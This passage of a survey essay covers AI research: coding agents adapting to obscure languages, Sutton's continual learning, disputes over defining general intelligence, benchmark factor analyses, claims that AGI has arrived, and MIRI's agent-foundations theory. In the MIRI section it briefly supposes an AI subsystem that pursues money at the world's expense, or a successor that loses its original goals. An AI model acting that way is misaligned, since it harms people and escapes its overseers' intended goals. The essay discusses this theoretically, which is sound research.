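Han and colleagues suspected that the first stage of training, predicting human text, leaves a model with habits that later practice can't undo. They proposed using reinforcement learning from the start, on artificial tasks with a very small vocabulary. In support, they trained programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned only by reinforcement won 66 per cent of its games against one that had first imitated strong human players, and 92 per cent when a stricter penalty kept its opponent closer to human play. Han and colleagues acknowledged that without any penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could play equally well.

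A year later, models still seemed to score poorly in obscure programming languages. Sharma and Chopra set 80 problems that the best models solved perfectly in Python. In five obscure languages, the best score was 11.2 per cent. But the models had to write each program in one go, or with at most five rounds of corrections. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested models as agents that could keep files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck rose from 2.5 per cent, with only the documentation, to 98.8 per cent. Across four languages, it averaged 99.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 per cent.

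Both models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. This let them name things that Brainfuck leaves implicit. When the researchers forbade this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. Describing the method to a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, made no difference, but giving it a library of ready-made Python tools raised its score from 12 to 64.

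Han and colleagues' diagnosis now looks too pessimistic, since models that began with text prediction did learn to handle these languages, largely by translating unfamiliar problems into familiar ones, as a human programmer might. But six agents that scored within 7 points of one another on the standard SWE-bench Verified test were 88 points apart on these languages, so good results in ordinary programming evidently don't guarantee the ability to adapt. The companies keep their training data secret, so nobody outside can tell whether the better agents had practised in better environments.

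### One gap at a time

Even if each environment works, critics can object that people have to notice every weakness in a model and build an environment to fix it. Khurram Javed, a former student of Richard Sutton's, comes close to this objection in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview. He asks who would produce the artificial training data if all the AI companies' engineers went on holiday. He says that before anyone could teach a drone to find its way by echoes, somebody would have to know what a useful simulation of echoes looks like. When the interviewer mentions self-driving cars, which have learned a great deal in simulators, Javed replies that large teams had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed from real roads.

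The people who build environments are trying to automate this work. *EnvSched* describes Agent-World, a system that looks for gaps in a model's abilities and creates tasks to fill them. Developers can also hope that a large enough variety of tasks will teach skills that carry over to gaps nobody has noticed. The tasks in Endless Terminals did this to some extent.

This is a reasonable answer for office software, because people designed the software and wrote down how it works. It is weaker for the physical world, because a language model that simulates an environment can't teach an agent facts missing from the model's own training, such as how a particular robot's motors will wear out. Even with automation, people still have to choose the tests that reveal the gaps.

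### Sutton's case for learning that never stops

*The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text of people who scale up language models, but Sutton regards the models as both a good and a bad example of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human writing, which will run out. In July 2026, Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab with Javed, as Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

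His main complaint about language models in use is that "their weights never change." A model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but it does not form new concepts as it did during training. Sutton thinks no fixed system can be good enough, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent. An agent has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet.

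Simply leaving training switched on doesn't work. An update based on one new example can damage what a network already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Javed accepts that Cursor, a coding tool, updates some of its models by combining data from many users, but this doesn't let one person teach their own copy something specific. Oak Lab plans to use two remedies:

- *A separate learning rate for every weight.* Ordinary training often uses one value of η for the whole network. Oak's system would learn a value for each weight. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the parts of the network that need to change.
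- *A supply of new units.* A network starts with random weights, and training gradually uses up that variety. An algorithm called continual backpropagation keeps adding fresh units with random weights, and further training reveals which of them are useful.

Later steps would have the agent build its own model of the world, find useful abstractions and plan with them. Javed doubts that anyone could add the new learning rules to an existing language model, because the system has to learn how to learn from the beginning. The long-term target is a network with a trillion parameters running on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with today's memory chips. Sutton expects computers to become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so a design that would meet the target then would have to run on 2,000 watts now. Both base their arguments on trends and early algorithms rather than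 a working system.

Sutton responds to the successes in mathematics by pointing out that the rules of Lean and Go specify exactly what each step will do, so an agent can plan without learning how the world responds. That distinction is fair, and it explains why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about household robots. But Sutton also ridicules the idea that a system that has stopped learning could have PhD-level expertise. His view is hard to maintain after the proof, at least for mathematics. It is more persuasive for jobs that depend on months of experience with particular people and machines.

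### Choosing environments without defining intelligence

In a footnote to *AI-GAs*, Clune declined to define general intelligence beyond saying that it roughly means being at least as smart as people. The newer builders of training environments don't use a definition either. They ask whether a task can be completed, whether the checker recognises a correct solution and whether the model succeeds often enough to learn.

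Some of the builders' choices resemble a theory. Training one model in many worlds recalls Legg and Hutter's measure, but that measure gives most weight to the simplest environments, while builders favour useful tasks that a model can only just manage. Clune's idea of rewarding worlds in which past learning speeds up new learning is close to Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, but it can't have come from Chollet's paper, which appeared several months later. Oak Lab's plan is nearer to a recipe for intelligence, though it contains no exact definition. Sutton considers learning and having a goal central to any mind, and he has laid out steps for building one.

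Builders would gain more from a theory of transfer, which they could use to predict, before spending any money, whether training in a simulated office would teach a model anything about running a laboratory. Liu and colleagues' two features are a start. The guarantees in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* are mathematically firmer, but calculating one for a new subject requires tasks from that subject with known answers. For now, builders have to make the environment and train the model to find out whether the training transfers.

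## The dispute over whether general intelligence is one thing

A theory of transfer would explain how practice at one task helps with another. A theory of general intelligence also assumes that some common ability or kind of learning lies behind success at many tasks. If people and AI systems have only a collection of separate abilities, such a theory may have nothing to describe. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists.

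### Chess players and Turing machines

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. In chess, he said, people lack the memory to search through huge numbers of positions as strong programs do, so "we suck at it". He had objected to the term before, in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he said that his group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

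Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter had tried to measure and which means the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general" to describe a system whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, a Turing machine being an idealised computer. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he thought it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

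LeCun's example shows that people are poor at chess compared with machines, but generality concerns the range of things a system can do. A decathlete may lose every event to a specialist and still be the more versatile athlete. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Learning is harder than running an existing program, but taken literally, his claim about learning is false if brains are computable. Putnam's argument against Solomonoff's predictor would then apply to brains too, because for any computable learner, there is a computable sequence that it predicts wrongly every time.

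The more useful question is how wide a range of tasks a system can learn with the time, memory and data it has. LeCun and Hassabis may disagree about that less than they seem to, since both accept that people can learn a great deal but have limits.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define it as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

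They sort existing definitions of AGI by two questions. Must the system be able to do the tasks already, or only to learn them? And does the range include everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do? They then reject the definitions for one of three reasons:

- *Not feasible.* Legg and Hutter's definition demands strong performance in all computable environments, which no system with finite resources could achieve.
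- *Not consistent.* Chollet's definition and those based on human abilities call a limited range of tasks "general".
- *Not assessable.* OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tests.

The second objection is mostly about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that terminology matters when a field is choosing its goal. But nearly everyone who uses the term AGI would apply it to a machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do. The new definition also leaves "useful" undefined, and a learning speed means little until someone chooses which tasks to time. Choosing the range of tasks was also the difficulty with AGI.

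The paper recommends building specialist systems. Goldfeder and colleagues want one system for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is a good example, and training on one task can harm performance on another, as when Xi and colleagues' model got worse at shopping after practising in BabyAI. Mathematics is a counterexample, since Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, belongs to a family of models that also write software and answer everyday questions. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts inside. That is plausible, but it makes their claim hard to test, because they could explain any broad system's success this way.

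### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a mathematical result that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved results of this kind for learning and, with William Macready, for optimisation.

Three points are enough to show why it is true. Each point is labelled yes (Y) or no (N), so there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A learner is given the labels of points 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of point 3. One learner, the copier, repeats the label of point 2. Another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite label.

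| Points 1 and 2 | Point 3 | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Y | Y | right | wrong |
| Y Y | N | wrong | right |
| Y N | Y | wrong | right |
| Y N | N | right | wrong |
| N Y | Y | right | wrong |
| N Y | N | wrong | right |
| N N | Y | wrong | right |
| N N | N | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No rule can do better, because two labellings remain possible after the first two labels, one with a yes at point 3 and one with a no, and the average treats all labellings as equally likely. The first two labels therefore carry no information about the third, so learning from them doesn't help.

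The world we live in has regularities that a learner can use. Suppose 20 temperatures are listed in order, each labelled by whether ice melts at it. Of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible labellings, only 40 change label at most once. A learner that assumes at most one change can check both ends and, if they differ, keep halving the interval where the change must lie. It will have all 20 labels after at most seven checks. The same assumption helps find the weight that breaks a shelf or the price at which customers stop buying, so one assumption can be useful in many subjects.

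The theorem therefore proves that every successful learner relies on some assumption about its problems, but not that each subject needs its own learner. Goldfeder and colleagues restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This holds only if learning one task doesn't help with the others, but someone who learns arithmetic has already learned part of accountancy. How much tasks have in common is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

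*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes more cautiously that a claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose a system must succeed at 95 per cent of tasks and does so exactly. It no longer qualifies if a task it fails becomes slightly more common and one it passes becomes slightly rarer.

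This fragility comes mainly from the yes-or-no label. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others can change the average score by at most 0.01. Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The same is true of most interesting questions about what programs do, and people can still gather good evidence about a particular system.

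### How psychologists find a general factor

LeCun and Hassabis argued from examples and principles, but there is also statistical evidence. Psychologists measure the pattern behind Spearman's *g* roughly as follows:

1. Give several tests to a large group of people and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the *correlation* between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.
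3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*.
4. Work out what share of the total variation in scores it accounts for.

If five tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, which is 20 per cent if the tests are unrelated and 60 per cent if *r* is 0.5. A related method, *factor analysis*, estimates only the variation the tests have in common. In the same example it gives *r*, or 50 per cent, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

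Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cited average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different tests, and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. They then treated language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public site and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73.

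Later researchers found the same pattern with other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models and used principal component analysis. Nineteen of those models had results on all five main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained (%) |
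|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75 |
| Krakauer, original scores | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90 |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 77 |

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together, so Krakauer removed this trend. The general factor became weaker but remained strong. He also reports that its share of the variation fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even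 if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

He also looked for trade-offs by subtracting the general factor and correlating what was left. Competition mathematics then correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while the average correlation across all pairs was −0.24. The two clusters may be real, but the negative average is not evidence of trade-offs. Subtracting a general factor from five tests with nearly equal weights leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative, and this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

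### Why a common factor need not be a common ability

If models differed in a single underlying ability, their scores would show a strong general factor, but other causes can produce one too. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. That is close to the figure for people, although the example includes no general ability.

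Language models' scores in different subjects have a more obvious common cause. A company with a bigger budget can train a larger network on more law, medicine and algebra, and the network's scores will rise in all three even if it learns each one separately. Developers also train on much of the same internet text and aim to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. He built a statistical model in which size influences several distinct abilities, which in turn influence test scores. Without the dominant factor, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than one based on scaling laws. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, however, the number of parameters accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in general ability.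 They had no figures for the amount or quality of training data, which could explain much of the rest. They leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or what they call achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Language models don't get tired, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so chance affected their scores less than it affects people's. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery included no tests of spatial ability, which might have correlated less strongly with the rest.

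A general factor describes differences between systems and reveals little about how much one system's abilities vary from task to task. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 per cent on algebra, and 10, 12 and 14 per cent on reading clocks. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet the best model misreads most clocks. The rescaling in the first step hides this weakness because it removes the difference between the average algebra score of 70 and the average clock-reading score of 12.

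### Ten abilities and one score

To see how even a system's abilities are, one has to measure them separately against a fixed standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human tests. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and narrower ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

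| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. They include full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, a weakness Sutton criticizes in systems whose weights never change. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven profile "jagged".

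The total depends on adding the scores with equal weights. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI, even though it would make a poor colleague because it would forget every evening what it had learned during the day. If the scores were multiplied instead, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get 0, because each has a zero in at least one ability and the other scores could not offset it.

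The ten categories also may not suit machines, since abilities that are distinct in people may not be distinct in language models. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four groups taken from the same theory, but their statistical model produced some negative variances, which are impossible. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the standard is too narrow because it ignores useful things that people can't do. That matters less if the aim is only to find out whether a machine has reached the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, and they say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

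GPT-5 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so its score doesn't show what AI can do now. But the newer models are still uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

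The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, so Kelly and colleagues could measure consistency as well as ability. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on repeated attempts at all four versions, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent. Some fall is inevitable, since a model that makes random mistakes 3 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. But someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how often the whole job will go wrong.

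Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them, so their results show that gaps remain in what the models can do, but not how common such gaps are among easy tasks.

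This unevenness is consistent with the factor analyses, because a model can outperform others on every task and still be much worse at counting mugs than at proving theorems. A single theory would have to explain both the advantage across tasks and the unevenness between them, and a general factor alone explains only the advantage.

### Declaring that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

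The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's test of whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

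The results it did collect could support either side. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. It had also done very well on ARC's unfamiliar games, though ARC Prize did not count that as proof of AGI. The society also warned that a single model may not be able to do everything a company's models can do between them. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

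*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much a verdict on AGI depends on the definition used. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, applying several kinds of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychometrics or efficient learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and some of the evidence, including the ARC-AGI-2 results, is now out of date. Newer results might change individual verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

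People also change their standards for what counts as AGI. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, The Decoder reports. He now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that we were already starting to move past it, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear from these statements alone whether the two men disagreed about the technology or the meaning of the word.

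The confusion matters in practice because, as Aguilera Briones points out, a declaration of AGI can affect company valuations, regulation and contracts whose terms depend on it. Some of the definitions come from companies that stand to gain from a particular verdict. He recommends checking who wrote a definition, who can certify that a system meets it and who can revise it.

### Dropping the term or defining it better

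LeCun and his co-authors conclude that researchers should stop aiming at AGI. Krakauer would also prefer different language, and suggests describing the dimensions of intelligence, so that an animal and a machine could each be strong in some and weak in others. This is sensible for jagged systems, and engineers would lose little, since they can improve vision or memory without deciding whether the result is general. But laws, contracts and forecasts already use the term AGI, and people would still want to know whether a machine could do most of what a person can.

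Hendrycks and colleagues conclude instead that the field needs a precise definition. Their ten scores are a good start because anyone can see where a system falls short and argue about the weights. Majumdar's requirements apply to this definition as much as to any other. The requirements also suggest what Brockman and Huang could have added to their statements: which tasks they had in mind, how well and how reliably a system must do them, and with how much time, computation and human help. Others could then have checked whether Astra qualified, even if they preferred a different standard.

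## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and theory for the sake of safety

A precise definition of AGI would help people decide whether it had arrived, but not how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long based in Berkeley, California, looked for a theory that would help people control it. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, which tries to work out mathematically what it means for a machine to reason, plan and pursue a goal.

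### Aiming a rocket

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in a 2018 dialogue published by MIRI. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but has not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and correcting the course on the way. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, replies that nobody can describe any path from the Earth to the Moon, so no one who launches a rocket would know how to aim it.

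Beth's institute studies how an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth could fire a ball that circles the planet forever. Alfonso objects that real rockets won't come out of cannons. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannon problem, because anyone able to land on the Moon would find it easy. With Newton's laws, it takes one line to show that the required speed is √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres a second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius.

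Yudkowsky thought AI researchers likewise could not say what it would take to point a powerful system at a chosen goal. Beth wants to use mathematics to raise the chance of a safe landing from roughly zero, and to state ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes in them. She does not expect it to guarantee success.

*An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* replies that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because many of the other problems were at least as hard. Another objection, which Moravec might have made, is that engineers can launch a few rockets and learn from the misses. The dialogue leaves out the institute's main answer, which is that a smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goal might not leave anyone a second attempt. If so, understanding the system in advance is very valuable. But the danger is not evidence that intelligence obeys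 laws as simple as those of gravity.

### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The institute's equivalents of the cannon problem concern agents that are part of their own surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces them through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is this kind of agent, since it stands outside all the environments it considers. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it.

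Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it. Suppose she is a computer with a gigabyte of memory, in a room with nine others like her. Together, the ten memories hold 80 billion bits, of which hers holds 8 billion. Unless the contents are very repetitive, she can't record even one complete state of the room. She also needs some of her memory to think with.

This undermines the usual account of learning from evidence. Like AIXI, a Bayesian reasoner learns by ruling out possible worlds, and the theorems about how well it predicts rely on the true world being on its list. But every world on Emmy's list is at best an approximation.

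As an example of what can go wrong, suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. It starts out thinking these equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds on the first possibility by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once heads lead by 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the agent is more than 99 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. If the tosses never stop, tails will eventually lead by 12, and the agent will be just as sure that the coin favours tails. It will keep switching between these two beliefs forever.

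MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists one response, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, among the institute's most interesting public work of that year. Roughly, it lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world and plan for the worst case in the rest. People get by with incomplete models, so agents like Emmy can exist, but no account of how such an agent should learn is yet as definite as the theorems about AIXI.

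Demski and Garrabrant describe three other problems that come from being part of the world:

- *Delegation.* An agent may want to build a successor more intelligent than itself, or improve itself, without losing its original goals. People who build AI are in the same position. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have relied on proof here, but Löb's theorem makes it hard for a formal system to trust reasoning at least as powerful as its own.
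- *Subsystems.* An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may then pursue money at the world's expense. A broad enough search for solutions could also produce such a part by accident.
- *Decisions.* To choose the best action, an agent has to consider what would happen if it acted differently. But its choice is itself a fact about the world, and an agent that knows itself well may already know what it will do. If it gives an action probability 0, the standard formula for the value of that action tells it to divide 0 by 0.

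Switching from probability to logic makes the last problem worse. Imagine an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and can prove things about it. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5:

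1. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".
2. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the 5.
3. P is then true. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half holds. The second half holds because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
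5. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Nobody would build this agent on purpose, and a chatbot offered the two notes takes the 10. The puzzle is useful because the agent reaches an absurd decision through valid steps. This shows that sensible agents must mean something different from what a logician means by "if I took the 10". The puzzle is not evidence that trained networks make the same mistake.

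### Logical induction

Emmy also doesn't have time to work out everything that follows from what she knows. In 2016 mathematicians had plenty of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still a conjecture, but they had no rule for how confident the evidence should make them, and ordinary probability theory does not supply one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't done the calculation can't be that sure.

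Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent. Every day a slow but reliable theorem prover publishes more results, and the reasoner adjusts its prices. The reasoner counts as a *logical inductor* if no trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The rule covers only reasonably fast programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

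Two examples show how this constrains the prices. Suppose the reasoner knows that a program can't output both 0 and 1, but prices each claim at 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and will have to pay out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with other programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must stop making it, even before it can run the programs. Or suppose the reasoner keeps charging 15 cents for claims that particular distant digits of π are 7. About a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a trader who sells those shares gains about 5 cents on each, on average. The price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

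Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard. It simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. They proved that the resulting beliefs become logically consistent in the limit and reflect patterns in mathematics well before the theorem prover confirms them. The reasoner also learns what its own beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is relevant to delegation because a future self that has thought for longer is a kind of more capable successor.

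*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and explains how its market handles statements that nobody can prove or refute. The method values a trader's shares in every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far, which keeps the prices of a statement and its negation adding up to $1. If shares paid out only on a proof, their prices would instead measure whether a statement was provable.

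Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and listed its drawbacks, which are severe for engineering purposes. It wastes computation, and it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that is, so they offer little reassurance about what a machine will do in its first week. The algorithm was still a real advance, made without drawing on neural networks, on a question that philosophers and statisticians had discussed since at least 1950.

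### Momentum or fitness

The rocket analogy rests on the assumption that there are laws to find. In 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo called this outlook "realism about rationality" and doubted it. Physicists, he noted, can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for a beetle's fitness, because it depends on the beetle's whole body, its genes and where it lives. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. Human minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copies anyone has made.

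Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, largely accepted the comparison but not the conclusion. Biologists can't calculate a beetle's fitness, yet they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution, which explains why species resemble one another. A theory of agency could be useful in the same way.

Ngo then compared perfect rationality to perfect fitness. Even people who understand evolution can't make sense of a *perfectly* fit animal, such as one that lives forever and has unlimited young. If perfect rationality is equally meaningless, studying ideal agents is a poor way to learn about real ones. Leike and Hutter's failure to find a satisfactory standard of optimal behaviour for AIXI gives this some support. Demski answered that logical induction had moved away from ideal agents by addressing how a reasoner with limited time should improve. Logical induction does have that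 aim, but its algorithm still needs an impractical amount of computation.

Another participant asked how precise a theory has to be before anyone can build on it. A programmer can write x + y without thinking about circuits, because addition on a computer nearly always works as described. Engineers can build many layers on an idea that reliable. A rough theory supports only conclusions close to it. Doctors can infer from the theory of evolution, for instance, that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The institute's research was so far from the networks that companies train that it would have had to be precise to affect them. Demski replied that a good security argument needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and not an exact model of everything. But those assumptions have to be about the system that somebody builds, and a theory of ideal reasoners doesn't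 supply them for a network with billions of trained weights.

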